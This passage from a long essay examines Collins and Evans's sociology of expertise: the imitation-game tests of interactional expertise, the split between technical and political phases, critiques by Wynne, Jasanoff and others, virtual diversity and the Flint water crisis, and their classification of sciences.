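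Collins and Evans do offer continuity between bodies of knowledge as a test. A sheep farmer's knowledge is continuous with a radiation ecologist's because both concern what sheep eat and where they graze, and each could correct the other. An astrologer's knowledge has no such connection to the ecologist's. Collins and Evans add that a field may gain or lose acceptance over time. The test works for astrology, but it would not help a health minister with acupuncture, because the parties disagree about whether acupuncture is continuous with medicine.

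Steven Yearley, a sociologist who refereed the paper, used Tracey Emin's unmade bed, which the Tate Gallery had exhibited as art, to raise a similar difficulty. If only people with the right gallery-going experience are competent to judge it, should nobody else have an opinion? Collins and Evans replied that artists make art for people to experience, so audiences have a claim to interpret it that they don't have with a measurement in physics. Beyond that, they could only state a preference for a society in which scientists with experience of an esoteric specialism judge what counts as true within it. This answer is candid, but it gives people who prefer a different kind of society no reason to change their minds.

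### Passing for a physicist

Collins and Evans have tested interactional expertise more than any other part of their theory. They trace the idea to a dispute over whether a computer could be intelligent without a body. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought it could not. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist, pointed to a patient whom the neurologist Oliver Sacks called Madeleine, who was almost totally disabled from birth yet spoke fluently. Collins concluded that both men had a point. A community would have no talk about tennis if nobody had ever played it, but one person can learn to understand the game by talking to players.

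The strongest version of the claim is that someone who has only talked to practitioners could in principle match them in any test that uses language alone. Collins and Evans call this a conjecture that may be wrong. They admit that Sacks's account is unreliable evidence for it, and they now think it needs changing to allow for conditions that affect early brain development.

Collins and Evans test their conjecture with the imitation game, the parlour game on which Alan Turing based his test of machine intelligence. A judge puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the judge's own group and one who pretends to, and tries to tell them apart. In one version a sighted judge questions a sighted person and a blind person who pretends to see. In the reverse, a blind judge questions a blind person and a sighted person who pretends to be blind. The blind pretenders do much better,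 as one would expect if they have spent their lives among people who talk about what they see. Collins and Evans had expected to find the limit of their conjecture here and were surprised that they did not. Colour-blind people also passed for people with normal colour vision, according to Collins's account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008).

Collins then played the game himself. A gravitational-wave physicist set seven technical questions, which Collins and another such physicist answered by email. Nine more received both sets of answers, knowing that one set was his. Seven could not tell which was his, and two took Collins for the physicist. In 2006 the journal *Nature* reported that a sociologist had fooled physics judges. Collins dislikes that headline because he regards the result as a display of real understanding. He argues in *Faking it for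 physicists* (2006) that it proved outsiders such as peer reviewers and science journalists can gain this kind of expertise in a subject they have never formally studied.

One game is limited evidence for that claim. The rules banned mathematical questions, and the organisers edited the answers to remove obvious signs of style. Collins and Evans also tested whether other people could pass as physicists, but Collins's account doesn't include their results, so readers cannot tell whether the questions were simply easy.

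Collins's second test, in 2015, dealt with that problem. Sathyaprakash, a physics professor at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions, one of which asked whether a detector's data could be used to separate two identical signals that arrived a second apart. Nine people answered: three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew Collins's work on the subject, and Collins. The markers received the 72 answers in random order and gave each between one and four points, so totals could range from 8 to 32. The table gives the average total for each group.

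| Who answered | Marked by four gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by two social scientists who knew the work | Marked by two other social scientists | Marked by two physicists from other fields | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 22 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew the work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 18 | 11 |
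| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 18 | 28 |

The marks given by gravitational-wave physicists matter most, and they put Collins two points behind the specialists and six ahead of the astronomers. Easy questions cannot explain his lead over the astronomers. The astronomers scored only slightly higher than the social scientists, which supports the view that scientists have little special authority outside their specialism. The best-scoring astronomer had learned what he knew from seminars, review committees and popular articles.

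Less expert markers found it harder to tell the groups apart, and the two social scientists who did not know the field gave everyone roughly the same mark. Collins concludes that the public is very easy to fool. Two markers are too few to establish this, though the pattern across the columns is consistent with it.

The mark Collins gave himself exposed a mistake. On a question about the benefit of building a detector underground, he thought all the physicists had got it wrong, because he believed the main benefit was to escape the changing gravitational pull of wind-blown air on the mirrors. That had been the accepted view ten years earlier, but physicists had since decided that tiny ripples in the ground mattered far more. Collins had missed the change because he had been going to only about one meeting a year, and interactional expertise fades when people stop talking to practitioners.

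The evidence comes from one unusually committed sociologist, eight questions and a question-setter at his own university. Collins reports only the average score for the three physicists, so readers cannot see whether any of them scored below him. The game tests how well someone talks about physics, and Collins's fluency did not enable him to settle open questions in the field. His attempt to work out some principles of data analysis on his own led to a heated argument with the physicists, and he later called it futile and perhaps misguided. After the dispute with Barish, he had concluded that decisions about noise should stay with the core set, because Barish had to answer for them and nothing depended on what Collins thought.

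Plaisance and Kennedy argued in 2014 that Collins and Evans had changed the definition of interactional expertise by making a pass in the imitation game the criterion for it. They wanted to return to the looser wording of 2002, which required only that someone could "interact interestingly" with practitioners, so that more kinds of people could contribute to research. Collins and Evans replied that they had never required a pass, since most of their experiments compare groups and few researchers could match Collins's years in the field. They said the 2002 wording described what a sociologist needs to study a science, and that they had never meant it to qualify people to contribute to the research.

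Collins and Evans suggest asking anyone who claims interactional expertise whether they could pass an imitation game under ideal conditions, how long they have spent among the core scientists, and whether they know, without being told, which papers those scientists take seriously. The imaginary game is a weak safeguard because, as Collins and Evans observe, campaigners against vaccines often believe they understand the science when they do not. Time spent among specialists is a better test because other people can check it.

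Another critic disagreed with Collins and Evans about what the experiments were for, though neither side disputed the scores. *The Imitation Game* (2019) re-examined a range of the experiments from a "generative" point of view, which roughly means asking what an experiment brings about as well as what existing ability it measures. Collins and Evans liked the detailed work but criticised the framing, and the critic replied that they had misread an article meant to show the method's value.

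### The technical phase and the political phase

Collins and Evans divide a public decision into a technical phase, in which merit entitles people to judge the facts, and a political phase, in which people choose by right. The phases need not follow one another, because Collins and Evans use "phase" as it is used in the study of materials, where ice and water can exist side by side.

To separate the two grounds for taking part, Collins and Evans imagine that a group of London financiers bought the Cumbrian farms as a private weekend resort just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. Most of the rights that come with owning the sheep would have passed to the financiers, while all the knowledge of the sheep would have stayed with the farmers. The financiers could have decided whether to sell the flock at a loss, but they could not have told the ministry how long the valley grass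 would last. The example shows that a stake and a skill are different things, but not that every question in a real decision belongs wholly to one phase.

People also take part in the two phases in different ways. Someone with a stake can vote, answer a survey or send a solicitor, but someone with a skill has to take part in person, because new problems keep coming up and nobody can exercise a skill on another person's behalf. This seems to conflict with the advice that the farmers should have had a representative, unless the representative passes on only what the farmers know and goes back to them whenever the scientists raise something new.

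Collins and Evans accept that politics can influence the technical phase. Steven Shapin, a historian of science, found that anatomists in nineteenth-century Edinburgh saw features in the brain that matched their positions in local politics. Collins and Evans reply that it would still have been wrong for the anatomists to consult Edinburgh's politicians about the structure of the brain. They argue that scientists cannot keep out every such influence but, like judges, should try to remove any they notice.

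The hardest cases are those in which a mistake could kill people. Collins once imagined a case in which gravitational waves caused cancer in people who lived near power lines. Collins and Evans say that the risk to lives should not make physicists more willing to believe in strong gravitational waves, though they might describe their uncertainty differently. A doubt too small to justify more research in physics could be large enough to justify caution over public health, and an outsider with interactional expertise might prompt the physicists to say so. The stakes may therefore affect the physicists' advice but not their findings, a distinction that critics of the two phases do not accept.

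### More participation in some cases, less in others

On this theory, officials should have brought in the Cumbrian farmers from the start, and researchers should have let in the AIDS activists sooner. Collins and Evans also discuss British farm workers who used the weedkiller 2,4,5-T. A scientific committee had judged it safe if people took the proper precautions, but the workers knew that nobody could take those precautions in the conditions where they sprayed. People with repetitive strain injury have a similar claim to be included, since living with the illness every day gives them some of the knowledge needed to understand it.

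Collins and Evans treat the televised crash of the nuclear fuel flask as a case in which the public lacked the expertise to judge a test. When Collins showed film of the crash to university staff and asked them to criticise the test, they always missed the features that Greenpeace's experts had pointed out. For the same reason, Collins and Evans deny that parents' experience entitled them to a say on whether MMR causes autism.

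Some groups' expertise needs careful assessment. People who live near a proposed quarry know exactly what it would do to their valley, but they may know nothing about how it would benefit the county. Scientists have invited stage magicians to investigate claims that the scientists found incredible, such as the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste's report that water keeps a memory of substances dissolved in it. This could be a sensible use of the magicians' experience with trickery, but Collins and Evans suspect that more often the scientists wanted to reject the claims quickly and publicly without the tedious work of showing that there was no effect.

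They also deny that control by a small group is always a fault. In Britain a committee made up mainly of economists sets interest rates, and hardly anyone demands more public participation. But elected politicians set the committee's target, so the example supports expert control only after they have made the political choice.

Collins and Evans's theory should be judged by how well it distinguishes between cases. It gives the right answer for both the farmers and the MMR parents, and a reason for each. Collins and Evans also count it as a strength that the theory's advice varies, but that is not enough, because random advice would vary too.

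The theory fits the PACE trial less well. The patients who questioned the recovery threshold knew the illness, but anyone who read the protocol and the 2013 paper could have found the same flaw. Others could check the patients' criticism without first deciding whether they were experts. Collins and Evans could fairly answer that officials receive many more complaints than they can check, and that Weber's 1996 paper would have looked worth checking too. But if a claim is quick to check, it makes more sense to check it than to assess the expertise of the person making it.

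### Later versions

Collins, Weinel and Evans (2010) argue against "technological populism" in *The politics and policy of the Third Wave*. Their rule for governments, the minimal default position, is to ask and answer as many technical questions as is reasonable, and to publicise the questions and answers as widely as possible before deciding. They say the decision itself is always political, so politicians remain free to act against the advice, but everyone can see what it was. Under this rule Mbeki could have refused the drugs on grounds of cost and answered to voters for it, but only after letting them see what AIDS specialists thought of the treatment.

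In *Why Democracies Need Science* (2017), Collins and Evans made the preference that had met Yearley's objection central to their theory. They describe science as a moral enterprise whose values should matter to everyone, and argue that a democracy should choose to uphold it for that reason. They call this position elective modernism.

In a later paper on populism, Collins and Evans explain why they prefer to defend science by its values rather than its results. They argue that too much respect for the truth and efficacy of science can turn democracy into technocracy, whereas valuing the independence of scientific opinion harms democracy no more than valuing the independence of judges. The comparison is attractive, but a parent choosing a vaccine wants to know that it works, and is unlikely to be satisfied just because the people who tested it had good values.

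The 2017 book also proposes a new institution, the Owls. The name comes from a classification of scientists as eagles, hawks, owls and vultures, an analogy that *Do democracies need knOWLedge?* (2020), a review of the book, traces to the physicist Richard Feynman. According to Shalizi, in *Common Sense Keeps Breaking Through*, the Owls would be sociologists of science and a few sociologically minded scientists, who would advise governments on whether a scientific controversy is real. Most of them would therefore have the same training as Collins and Evans.

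The Owls would help outsiders tell which technical claims specialists take seriously. In 1992 Weber wrote to his representatives in Congress that his new theory made the expensive detectors a waste of money. Collins points out that physicists could easily judge this claim but a politician could not. The Owls could have told the politician that almost no specialist agreed with Weber. When specialists are divided, the Owls could tell a government how deep the division is, but not which side to believe.

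## The charge that the theory restores technocracy

If sociologists can tell a government which specialists deserve a hearing, and everyone else has to wait for a vote, the result may look a lot like the technocracy that Collins and Evans say they reject. Collins (2016) recalls in *Preprints* that they had meant their 2002 paper as a small addition to their field and that the opposition surprised them. In June 2003 *Social Studies of Science*, the journal that had published it, carried three replies. Jasanoff (2003), in *Breaking the Waves in Science Studies*, disputed the story of the three waves and, more seriously, Collins and Evans's idea of what public participation is for. Wynne (2003), in *Seasick on the Third Wave?*, objected that they had misunderstood what the public was arguing about. Arie Rip, a Dutch scholar of science policy, drew attention to how people come to count as experts.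 Collins and Evans answered with *King Canute Meets the Beach Boys*, and the two sides have argued on and off since.

Most of the dispute concerns four assumptions that Collins and Evans make: that facts and choices can be separated in a public decision, that somebody has decided what the question is before the experts arrive, that a sociologist can identify experts without taking a side, and that people take part to improve the decision.

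### Separating facts from choices

Collins and Evans's theory depends on the distinction between the technical phase and the political phase. In 2011 the political scientist Frank Fischer asked whether they were returning to the fact–value dichotomy, the doctrine that experts can supply neutral facts and leave the value judgments to politicians. Fischer belongs to a school of policy analysis that has argued for decades that supposedly neutral facts already contain many values.

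Limits on chemicals are a good example. Suppose a laboratory feeds a chemical to rats and finds no harm up to 50 milligrams a day for each kilogram of body weight. Nobody has tested it on people. Regulators commonly divide such a figure by ten, in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by ten again, because some people are more sensitive than others. The daily limit becomes 0.5 milligrams per kilogram, or 30 milligrams for someone who weighs 60 kilograms. If the regulators had divided by ten only once, that person's limit would be 300 milligrams. Neither factor of ten came from an experiment on this chemical. Both reflect how cautious officials think they should be, but the public receives them as part of a scientific number.

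The US National Research Council recognised choices like these as matters of policy in 1983. Wynne told Antonsen and Nilsen (2013), in *Strife of Brian*, that no regulator anywhere had yet properly acted on this insight. He also described a case in which the choices were much better hidden. In the early 1980s he worked at an East–West research institute in Austria, whose energy group had published *Energy in a Finite World*, an influential study based on computer models with hundreds of parameters and thousands of variables. According to Wynne, its message was that the world needed a new nuclear power station every two days for fifty years. Bill Keepin, who had worked with the energy group, discovered that the models added nothing to the results. Anyone could have worked them out from the starting assumptions on a pocket calculator, and nobody had checked the assumptions.

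Wynne and Keepin published their analysis in 1984. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist who was relying on the energy study to defend the institute in Washington, sent their paper to colleagues for review, found nothing wrong with it, and supported them. This account was given three decades later by one of the people it credits. If it is right, a political programme had passed for a scientific result for several years, and discovering this took someone with the skill to examine the models.

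In 2025, Collins and colleagues defended the separation of science and politics against the sociologist Brice Laurent, who had accused them of "dualism" for treating the two as different things. They agree that science and politics mingle, which Collins had helped to show in the 1970s. But they compare the mixture to an emulsion of oil and water, in which the liquids are hard to separate and yet remain distinct. They add that dualism cannot be a mistake in itself unless it is also a mistake to distinguish wet from dry.

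The rat figures support them, because the 50 is a finding, the two tens are choices, and a committee can print the finding and the choices on separate lines. Wynne's own remedy depends on being able to tell a choice from a finding. He told Antonsen and Nilsen that if he chaired a panel of experts, he would point out such choices within what passed for science, so that politicians would have to justify them in public.

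Collins and Evans therefore have the stronger argument about the concept, but they are weaker on the practice. They do not say whose job it is to separate a report's choices from its findings, and the people who made the choices are badly placed to notice them. Nobody at the institute had that job, which is why the energy study got as far as it did.

### Who sets the question

Framing means deciding what the question is, which outcomes count and what evidence is relevant, before anyone answers it. Between 2000 and 2002 researchers planted maize in dozens of British fields, using a genetically modified (GM) variety in half of each field and an ordinary variety in the other half. The GM maize could survive a powerful weedkiller, so farmers could spray it over the growing crop, and the government wanted to know whether this would leave less food for insects and birds. In 2003 the researchers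 reported that there were more weeds and weed seeds in the GM maize than in the ordinary maize, but fewer in GM beet and oilseed rape than in the ordinary varieties of those crops.

The result for maize depended on how the ordinary maize in the other half of each field was grown. Farmers had treated most of it with atrazine or a close relative, weedkillers that the European Union was about to withdraw. Joe Perry and colleagues recalculated in 2004 and found that the withdrawal would shrink the GM crop's advantage without removing it. That year a parliamentary committee raised the larger objection that the trials compared GM crops only with intensive conventional farming. Suppose the ordinary half-field supports 100 insects, the GM half supports 110, and a less intensively farmed field supports 200. The GM crop then supports 10% more insects than ordinary maize and 45% fewer than the less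 intensively farmed field. Both figures are correct, and a minister can't choose between them by counting more insects, because the choice depends on what sort of countryside people want.

Wynne makes the same complaint about the European Food Safety Authority, which advises the EU on GM crops and uses normal intensive farming as its baseline. The authority answers the questions the European Commission gives it. It has also treated Europe as a single environment, although a crop that is harmless in one country may cause problems in another with different wildlife or more organic farms. Wynne thinks it does this for commercial and political reasons, because importers want one approval for the whole market and the Commission wants to provide it.

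He calls the underlying habit propositionalism, which means treating a public dispute as a disagreement about whether a statement like "this maize harms wildlife no more than ordinary maize does" is true. An Austrian farmer may accept every measurement and still oppose the crop, because its pollen could make her neighbours lose their organic certificates or because she does not want to depend on one company for seed. Officials who think the dispute is about the statement will decide that she has misunderstood the risk. Wynne (2008) argues in *Elephants in the rooms where publics encounter “science”?* that this is why the deficit model keeps coming back after everyone has renounced it. Once officials have decided that an issue is only about risk, they can explain dissent no other way than as ignorance of the risk.

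Collins, Evans and Weinel (2017), in *STS as science or politics?*, complain that Jasanoff repeats this objection "as though saying it enough times will make it true". They insist that their theory builds on the earlier work about framing and does not replace it, and they leave framing to the political phase, where everyone has a say. Wynne does not deny that trained scientists have an advantage over other people on technical questions within their training. The two positions, as stated, are closer than the tone of the dispute suggests.

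A dispute over European law shows where Collins and Evans still differ from Wynne. Around 2010 the European Commission, under pressure from countries that kept refusing approved GM crops, proposed letting governments refuse them, but only on non-scientific grounds. This was very close to the division that Collins and Evans recommend, in which experts settle the facts and elected governments make the choice. Wynne and the ecologist Fern Wickson objected. Austria's case rested partly on the scientific claim that its fields and farms faced different risks, and the proposal would have excluded that claim because the European Food Safety Authority had already assessed the crops. The final law, passed in 2015, let governments cite reasons such as land use and farming policy as long as these did not conflict with the authority's assessment. Nineteen countries used it to keep the crops off all or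 part of their land.

Those countries got the outcome they wanted, so the division worked politically. But it also protected the authority's frame from scientific criticism, as Wynne had feared. Collins and Evans would presumably reply that Austria's ecologists were experts and belonged in the technical phase. That is true, but they would then be conceding that the frame is disputed repeatedly during the technical phase and that a vote at the start will not settle it. Committees choose a comparator or a typical dose halfway through their work, often without noticing.

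Noticing such a choice usually takes some technical knowledge, but anyone can have a view on it once it has been pointed out. People with interactional expertise, who can follow specialists without being specialists, should be good at noticing these choices. Collins and Evans mostly want such people to help answer the committee's question. They could equally ask them to find out what question the committee has actually been answering, and Wynne would have little reason to object.

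### Picking the experts

In their 2017 paper, Collins, Evans and Weinel claim that scholars of science and technology "are experts on expertise". On this view, a sociologist who has spent years watching scientists reach agreement can report who the specialists are and how far they agree, much as an anthropologist can identify a village's elders without judging what they say.

Jasanoff regards expertise as something people acquire and use inside particular institutions, and doubts that it exists independently of them. A court and a regulator may therefore recognise different experts on the same subject, and so may two countries. Wynne cites comparative studies from the 1970s and 1980s in which national committees read the same research on a chemical and reached different decisions, usually because each had assumed a different typical use. Rip called his comment *Constructing Expertise*. If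 people construct expertise, a sociologist who announces who the experts are is helping to construct it.

Collins and Evans concluded in 2002 that sociologists might have a duty to influence events as well as study them, because governments cannot wait for a dispute to end before choosing advisers. But they deny that this means favouring one of the parties.

*Misguided Boundary Work in Studies of Expertise*, Epstein's contribution to the 2011 exchange, called in its subtitle for a return to the evidence. The evidence he knows best is awkward for anyone who would admit people only on the basis of what they already know. A sociologist applying the theory on the day of Mark Harrington's error-filled first talk to AIDS researchers would have been right to exclude him. He became an expert partly because researchers had to put up with him while he learned. Collins and Evans can answer that their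 categories describe what a person knows now, that people move between them, and that most beginners do not become experts as Harrington did. But a government that admitted only people who had already qualified would have fewer experts like him to consult later.

The argument about taking sides became much angrier after the Brexit vote and Donald Trump's first election. In early 2017 Sergio Sismondo, the editor of *Social Studies of Science*, denied that his field had any responsibility for "post-truth" politics. He wrote that its scholars had long said that scientific facts "could be otherwise", but very rarely that they could *easily* be otherwise, because establishing a fact takes a great deal of work. He called the debate about expertise "oddly irrelevant" to the problem.

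Collins and colleagues replied that post-truth also takes hard work, and gave Goebbels's propaganda as an example. In their view, the problem lay in the field's central discovery. Sociologists had explained true and false scientific beliefs in the same way, a rule they call symmetry, and had found political work where earlier scholars saw only experiment. Collins and colleagues argued that this made room for more democracy in science, but also for every other kind of politics, including that of the radical right. They claimed only that the sociologists' outlook resonates with post-truth, and left open whether one caused the other. That caution was justified, since neither side identified a populist who had learned anything from the sociology of science. Symmetry could also be consistent with post-truth without supporting it.

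They made a better argument in the same paper. If science is just another form of politics, they asked, why are sociologists horrified to learn that tobacco and oil companies paid scientists to keep up a sham controversy, and indignant that officials ignored the farm workers who sprayed 2,4,5-T? Sociologists evidently already think that some people know what they are talking about and others are pretending to. This is hard to answer, because it shows that the critics also pick experts, by standards they rarely write down.

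Wynne does so too. He says he only exposes hidden choices and leaves a democratic society to make them. But he also proposes an inverse law, under which people with more power question their own assumptions less. Darrin Durant, who studies expertise and democracy, had read him as saying that laypeople are self-critical by nature and experts are not. Wynne denies this and says the difference comes from their situations. He describes a Cumbrian farmer whose brother worked at Sellafield, and who openly considered how believing that the plant was to blame would hurt him among his neighbours. Powerful institutions, Wynne says, can push such contradictions on to other people. Perhaps they often do, but the National Cancer Institute had far more power than the Laetrile campaigners, and it was the institute that asked the country's doctors for evidence that it might be wrong. The law is an outsider's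 judgement about who thinks well, and it tends to favour one party.

Martin Weinel, the third member of the 2017 team, has shown how much a neutral analyst can establish. In 1999 Thabo Mbeki told South Africans that a large scientific literature found AZT to be dangerously toxic. To find out whether there was a live scientific controversy behind this, Weinel asked whether the claim connected with accepted science, whether the people making it had relevant expertise and had done research to support it, and whether specialists were openly arguing about it in the journals. He could investigate these questions without deciding for himself how AZT affects babies, and he concluded that the controversy was counterfeit. Caudill (2020), a professor of law, recommends this approach in *Expertise in Political Contexts* for dealing with governments that ignore scientists.

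Weinel's finding hurt Mbeki's case, but it was not partisan. The method worked because the question clearly belonged to a single community, the AIDS specialists. In Cumbria in June 1986, the question seemed to be about radiation, and the ministry's advisers had spent their careers on radiation. Only an analyst who already suspected that peat was the problem would have seen that ecologists who knew about peat should be consulted. Sociologists can identify whom a scientific community takes seriously, but identifying which community a problem belongs to requires some knowledge of the problem itself, and on that subject sociologists are laypeople.

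### Participation as a check on power

A person with no expertise may still be entitled to ask an expert awkward questions, just as a taxpayer does not need to be an accountant to insist that the council publish its accounts. Collins and Evans have most trouble with this part of Jasanoff's case. She trained as a lawyer and has studied American regulators for most of her career, and she thinks the theory mistakes the purpose of participation. Advisers use power on the public's behalf, so the public may demand to see what they are doing, make them give reasons and challenge how they have framed the question, whether or not any of this adds knowledge.

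American law applies this idea to federal rulemaking. Since 1946 federal agencies have had to publish most of their proposed rules, accept comments from anyone, and respond to the significant ones when they issue the final rule. A court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious point. Commenters need no qualifications, and the agency doesn't have to take their word for anything.

Durant argued in 2011 that the two camps were defending different ideas of democracy. He placed Collins and Evans near John Rawls and Jürgen Habermas, philosophers who think citizens should justify public decisions with reasons that people of different outlooks could accept. On that view, an agreed procedure for establishing facts belongs to everyone and protects the weak as much as the strong. He placed Wynne and Jasanoff closer to the politics of identity, whose defenders suspect that a supposedly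 neutral procedure suits the people who designed it. Suppose a public hearing on a new pesticide admits only evidence about health. A follower of Rawls may see a fair rule that stops the richest speaker from changing the subject. A critic will notice that the rule also stops a beekeeper from speaking about her livelihood.

Durant's account explains why the sides kept talking past each other, though it does not decide between them. It also fills a gap in the field, since most scholars of science and technology, as Brown notes in *Politicizing Science*, have examined science far more closely than politics or democracy. Both camps describe laboratory work in detail but often use words like "democratic" and "technocratic" as terms of praise and blame.

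Collins and Evans reply to Jasanoff that political power also needs a check. Their *Populism and Science* argues that too little science in government creates the conditions for populism, and that citizens should value independent experts, like judges, even when these get in the way of policies they like. Caudill relates that in 2019 White House officials barred a member of the State Department's intelligence staff from submitting written testimony that climate change could be "possibly catastrophic". Seeing experts only as people with too much power obscures the fact that a politician's staff can silence them, as happened here.

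Collins and colleagues clearly regard Jasanoff as careless about this danger. They quote a 2022 talk in Cambridge in which she said that expert institutions exercise authority "that is political in the very same way" as that of elected bodies. Her phrase is too strong, because voters can remove a government for its opinions, but a country that removed its statisticians for theirs would soon lose reliable statistics. Still, an advisory committee does use public authority, and the comparison with judges supports accountability as well as independence, since judges are independent but also sit in open court, publish their reasons and face appeals.

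Collins and Evans would leave accountability to the political phase, where every citizen keeps full rights. That is too late, because the things people need to see are inside the technical phase. When the Cumbrian farmers asked for measurements taken on the fells before Chernobyl, they forced nobody to agree with them, but the ministry's failure to produce any exposed a gap in its case. Alem Matthees could ask for the PACE data without being recognised as an expert, a status his critics would hardly have granted him. In both cases people without credentials improved the technical work and left the judging to those able to do it.

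Accountability can also be abused. In 2011, Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 American rules on toxic air pollution and found that industry groups had sent in about four-fifths of the public comments. Everyone has the right to comment, but the people who use it are mostly those who can pay a lawyer. The users of the battery additive AD-X2 thought they were holding a government scientist to account when their lobbying got him temporarily removed from his job. But they had gone beyond asking for his reasons and were punishing him for his answer. So Collins and Evans should drop the mistaken premise that participation exists only to improve decisions, but they can keep their limits on who judges the facts, because a right to an answer does not include a right to dictate it.

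### Virtual diversity

The latest round began in 2025, when Collins, Evans and Luis Reyes-Galindo made a proposal that seems conciliatory. They favour drawing scientists from more varied backgrounds as a matter of social justice, as they would in any other job. Contrary to a common view, they deny that this would usually produce better scientific knowledge. Their alternative, virtual diversity, is for scientists to spend a long time with a community's members, learning its knowledge until they can represent it accurately in technical discussions.

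The argument is partly arithmetical. Perhaps a dozen people do the work that settles a specialised question. If a community makes up 1% of the population and the profession mirrors the population exactly, the chance that a group of 12 includes at least one member of that community is about 11%. With hundreds of communities in the world, almost all of them will be missing from almost every such group. Collins and colleagues allow one notable exception, sex. Since women are half the population everywhere, the chance that 12 people drawn at random would all be men is about one in 4,000.

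Collins and colleagues say that a scientist's long apprenticeship is an unrealistic aim for most ordinary citizens. That is true, and it is a good reason not to expect recruitment across the whole profession to bring hill farmers into radioecology. But it is no reason against inviting hill farmers to advise. A ministry that wants to know about Cumbrian sheep can ask six farmers to sit on the panel, without waiting for someone from a farming family to earn a doctorate and join the right research team. The farmers would be there for what they know about sheep, and the theory of 2002 already counted them as experts on that.

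Four critics replied in the same journal. Banu Subramaniam argued that people who associate science with colonial oppression would not open up to its representatives. Charles Thorpe pointed to the old resentments of the Cumbrian farmers. Shobita Parthasarathy said that virtual diversity would erase "the emotion, urgency, and complex understanding of problems" that affected communities bring. Collins and colleagues answered that setting emotion and history aside makes science what it is, and that "commitment must be cooled".

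Those who want technical questions judged dispassionately are right when it comes to judging results. Michael Callen badly wanted pentamidine to work, and the trial he pressed for would have been worthless if its doctors had let that wish affect the count of infections. But if everyone had been dispassionate, there would have been no trial until the government got round to one. A scientist who learned what Callen knew, but didn't have his reason to hurry, would not have felt the same urgency to test the drug.

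### Flint

Parthasarathy cited the water crisis in Flint, Michigan, as evidence. Flint is a poor city with a Black majority, and in 2014 it had no effective local democracy because the governor had given the powers of its elected mayor and council to an emergency manager. That April, to save money, the city stopped buying treated water from Detroit and began drawing water from the Flint River. The treatment plant did not add the chemical that stops water from corroding old pipes. Residents complained of rashes and of brown, foul-smelling water. In October General Motors stopped using the water at its engine plant because it was rusting the parts, but officials kept telling residents that the water was safe.

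Early in 2015 Flint tested the tap of LeeAnne Walters, a mother of four, and found 104 parts of lead per billion. Federal rules require action if the 90th percentile of a city's samples exceeds 15. Walters read up on pipes and water treatment, and took her case to an official of the federal Environmental Protection Agency and then to Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech who specialises in lead in water. State officials, meanwhile, removed two high readings, including hers, from the city's sample, which lowered its official 90th percentile from above the limit to 11. Edwards's team posted 300 test kits to Flint. Residents collected the water themselves and returned more than 250 samples, whose 90th percentile was about 25. A local paediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, then found that the share of young children with raised lead in their blood had roughly doubled. In October 2015 Flint switched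 back to Detroit's water.

Parthasarathy considers Edwards exactly the kind of translator Collins and colleagues have in mind, and he succeeded with lead. But his focus on lead kept him from appreciating the residents' other problems, including an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease, a pneumonia caused by bacteria that thrive in poorly disinfected water. About 90 people in the county caught it in 2014 and 2015, and 12 died. She concludes that virtual diversity must fail because a translator's training limits what he hears.

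Collins and colleagues say that Edwards was not quite the kind of expert they have in mind. A better example would have dealt with every complaint in some way, because he would have understood the whole community, as a good anthropologist does. Parthasarathy emphasizes the failures in the case, but they consider it a partial success because virtual diversity solved one problem and showed how to solve the rest. They also wonder whether she knew enough of the science to tell local experts from residents who simply had a stake.

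Their first reply is too convenient, because if a translator who misses something was never a true translator, no failure can count against the proposal. To make it testable, they would have to say beforehand what qualifies someone as a translator, perhaps a certain time spent in the community or the residents' agreement that the translator understands them. Edwards might well have failed the second test, because some of the residents he had helped later turned against him. In 2018 he sued three of his critics for defamation, and a judge dismissed the case the next year. A community cannot dismiss an expert who has taken up its cause the way it can vote out a representative.

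Parthasarathy's reading also has a weakness. Edwards did consider Legionnaires' disease, and in 2016 his group published measurements of the bacteria's DNA in Flint's water. It is also far from clear that residents on an official panel would have found the outbreak sooner. They could see brown water and feel a rash, but to recognize that 90 cases of pneumonia were too many for a county of about 400,000 people, they would have needed the county's case records and the figures for a normal year, which they didn't have.

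Public officials did have the records. The county health department noticed the rise in cases in 2014 and suspected the water. In January 2015 one of its staff had to file a freedom of information request to get the treatment plant's data from the city, and in March he was still complaining that the city would not cooperate. The state did not tell the public about the outbreak until January 2016. Neither a translator nor a seat on the panel would have done much to get this information released. A rule requiring the county and the state to publish their counts as they came in might have saved lives, and any resident could have enforced it without knowing anything about bacteria.

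## What kind of question superintelligence is

Marc Edwards's team largely settled the dispute with officials over lead in Flint's water by measuring it, but nobody can take a sample of a superintelligence. In 2002 Collins and Evans classified sciences by whether specialists can hope to settle their questions, and recommended a different mix of experts and public for each type.

### Four types of science

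In normal science, specialists have no major disputes. An official who wants to know what is in a water sample can hire a chemist as a consultant. Nobody else has to take part unless someone reopens the matter, as lawyers do when they challenge a routine test in court.

Golem science, named after the strong but clumsy clay giant of Jewish legend, is science whose specialists disagree but could come to agree in time. In 2002 the examples included whether certain GM potatoes affected the stomach linings of rats, and how strong the link was between BSE and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, its human counterpart. The core set (the few specialists whose own work bears directly on the dispute) should settle the facts, along with anyone who has relevant practical experience. But ministers have to act in the meantime, and the public should have more say in their decisions than it would in normal science,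 because the specialists do not have the answer yet and may be working on a different question from the one that worries people. As the specialists come to agree, perhaps over decades, the public's say should shrink again.

Historical sciences study a single course of events that nobody can rerun in a laboratory, such as the effect of GM crops on a whole countryside. Collins and Evans do not expect specialists to agree on such matters in the foreseeable future, because the systems are too complicated to model accurately. A government therefore needs lasting institutions that bring experts and the public together.

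In a reflexive historical science, the outcome also depends on what people do. Climate science is one, because the temperature in 2100 depends on laws that parliaments have yet to pass. Recycling is a smaller example, because whether a scheme saves energy depends partly on how many households sort their rubbish. A forecaster therefore needs to know about households as well as lorries. For these sciences, Collins and Evans would bring specialists in politics, regulation and social life into the technical phase. They add that such policies need the public's participation to succeed.

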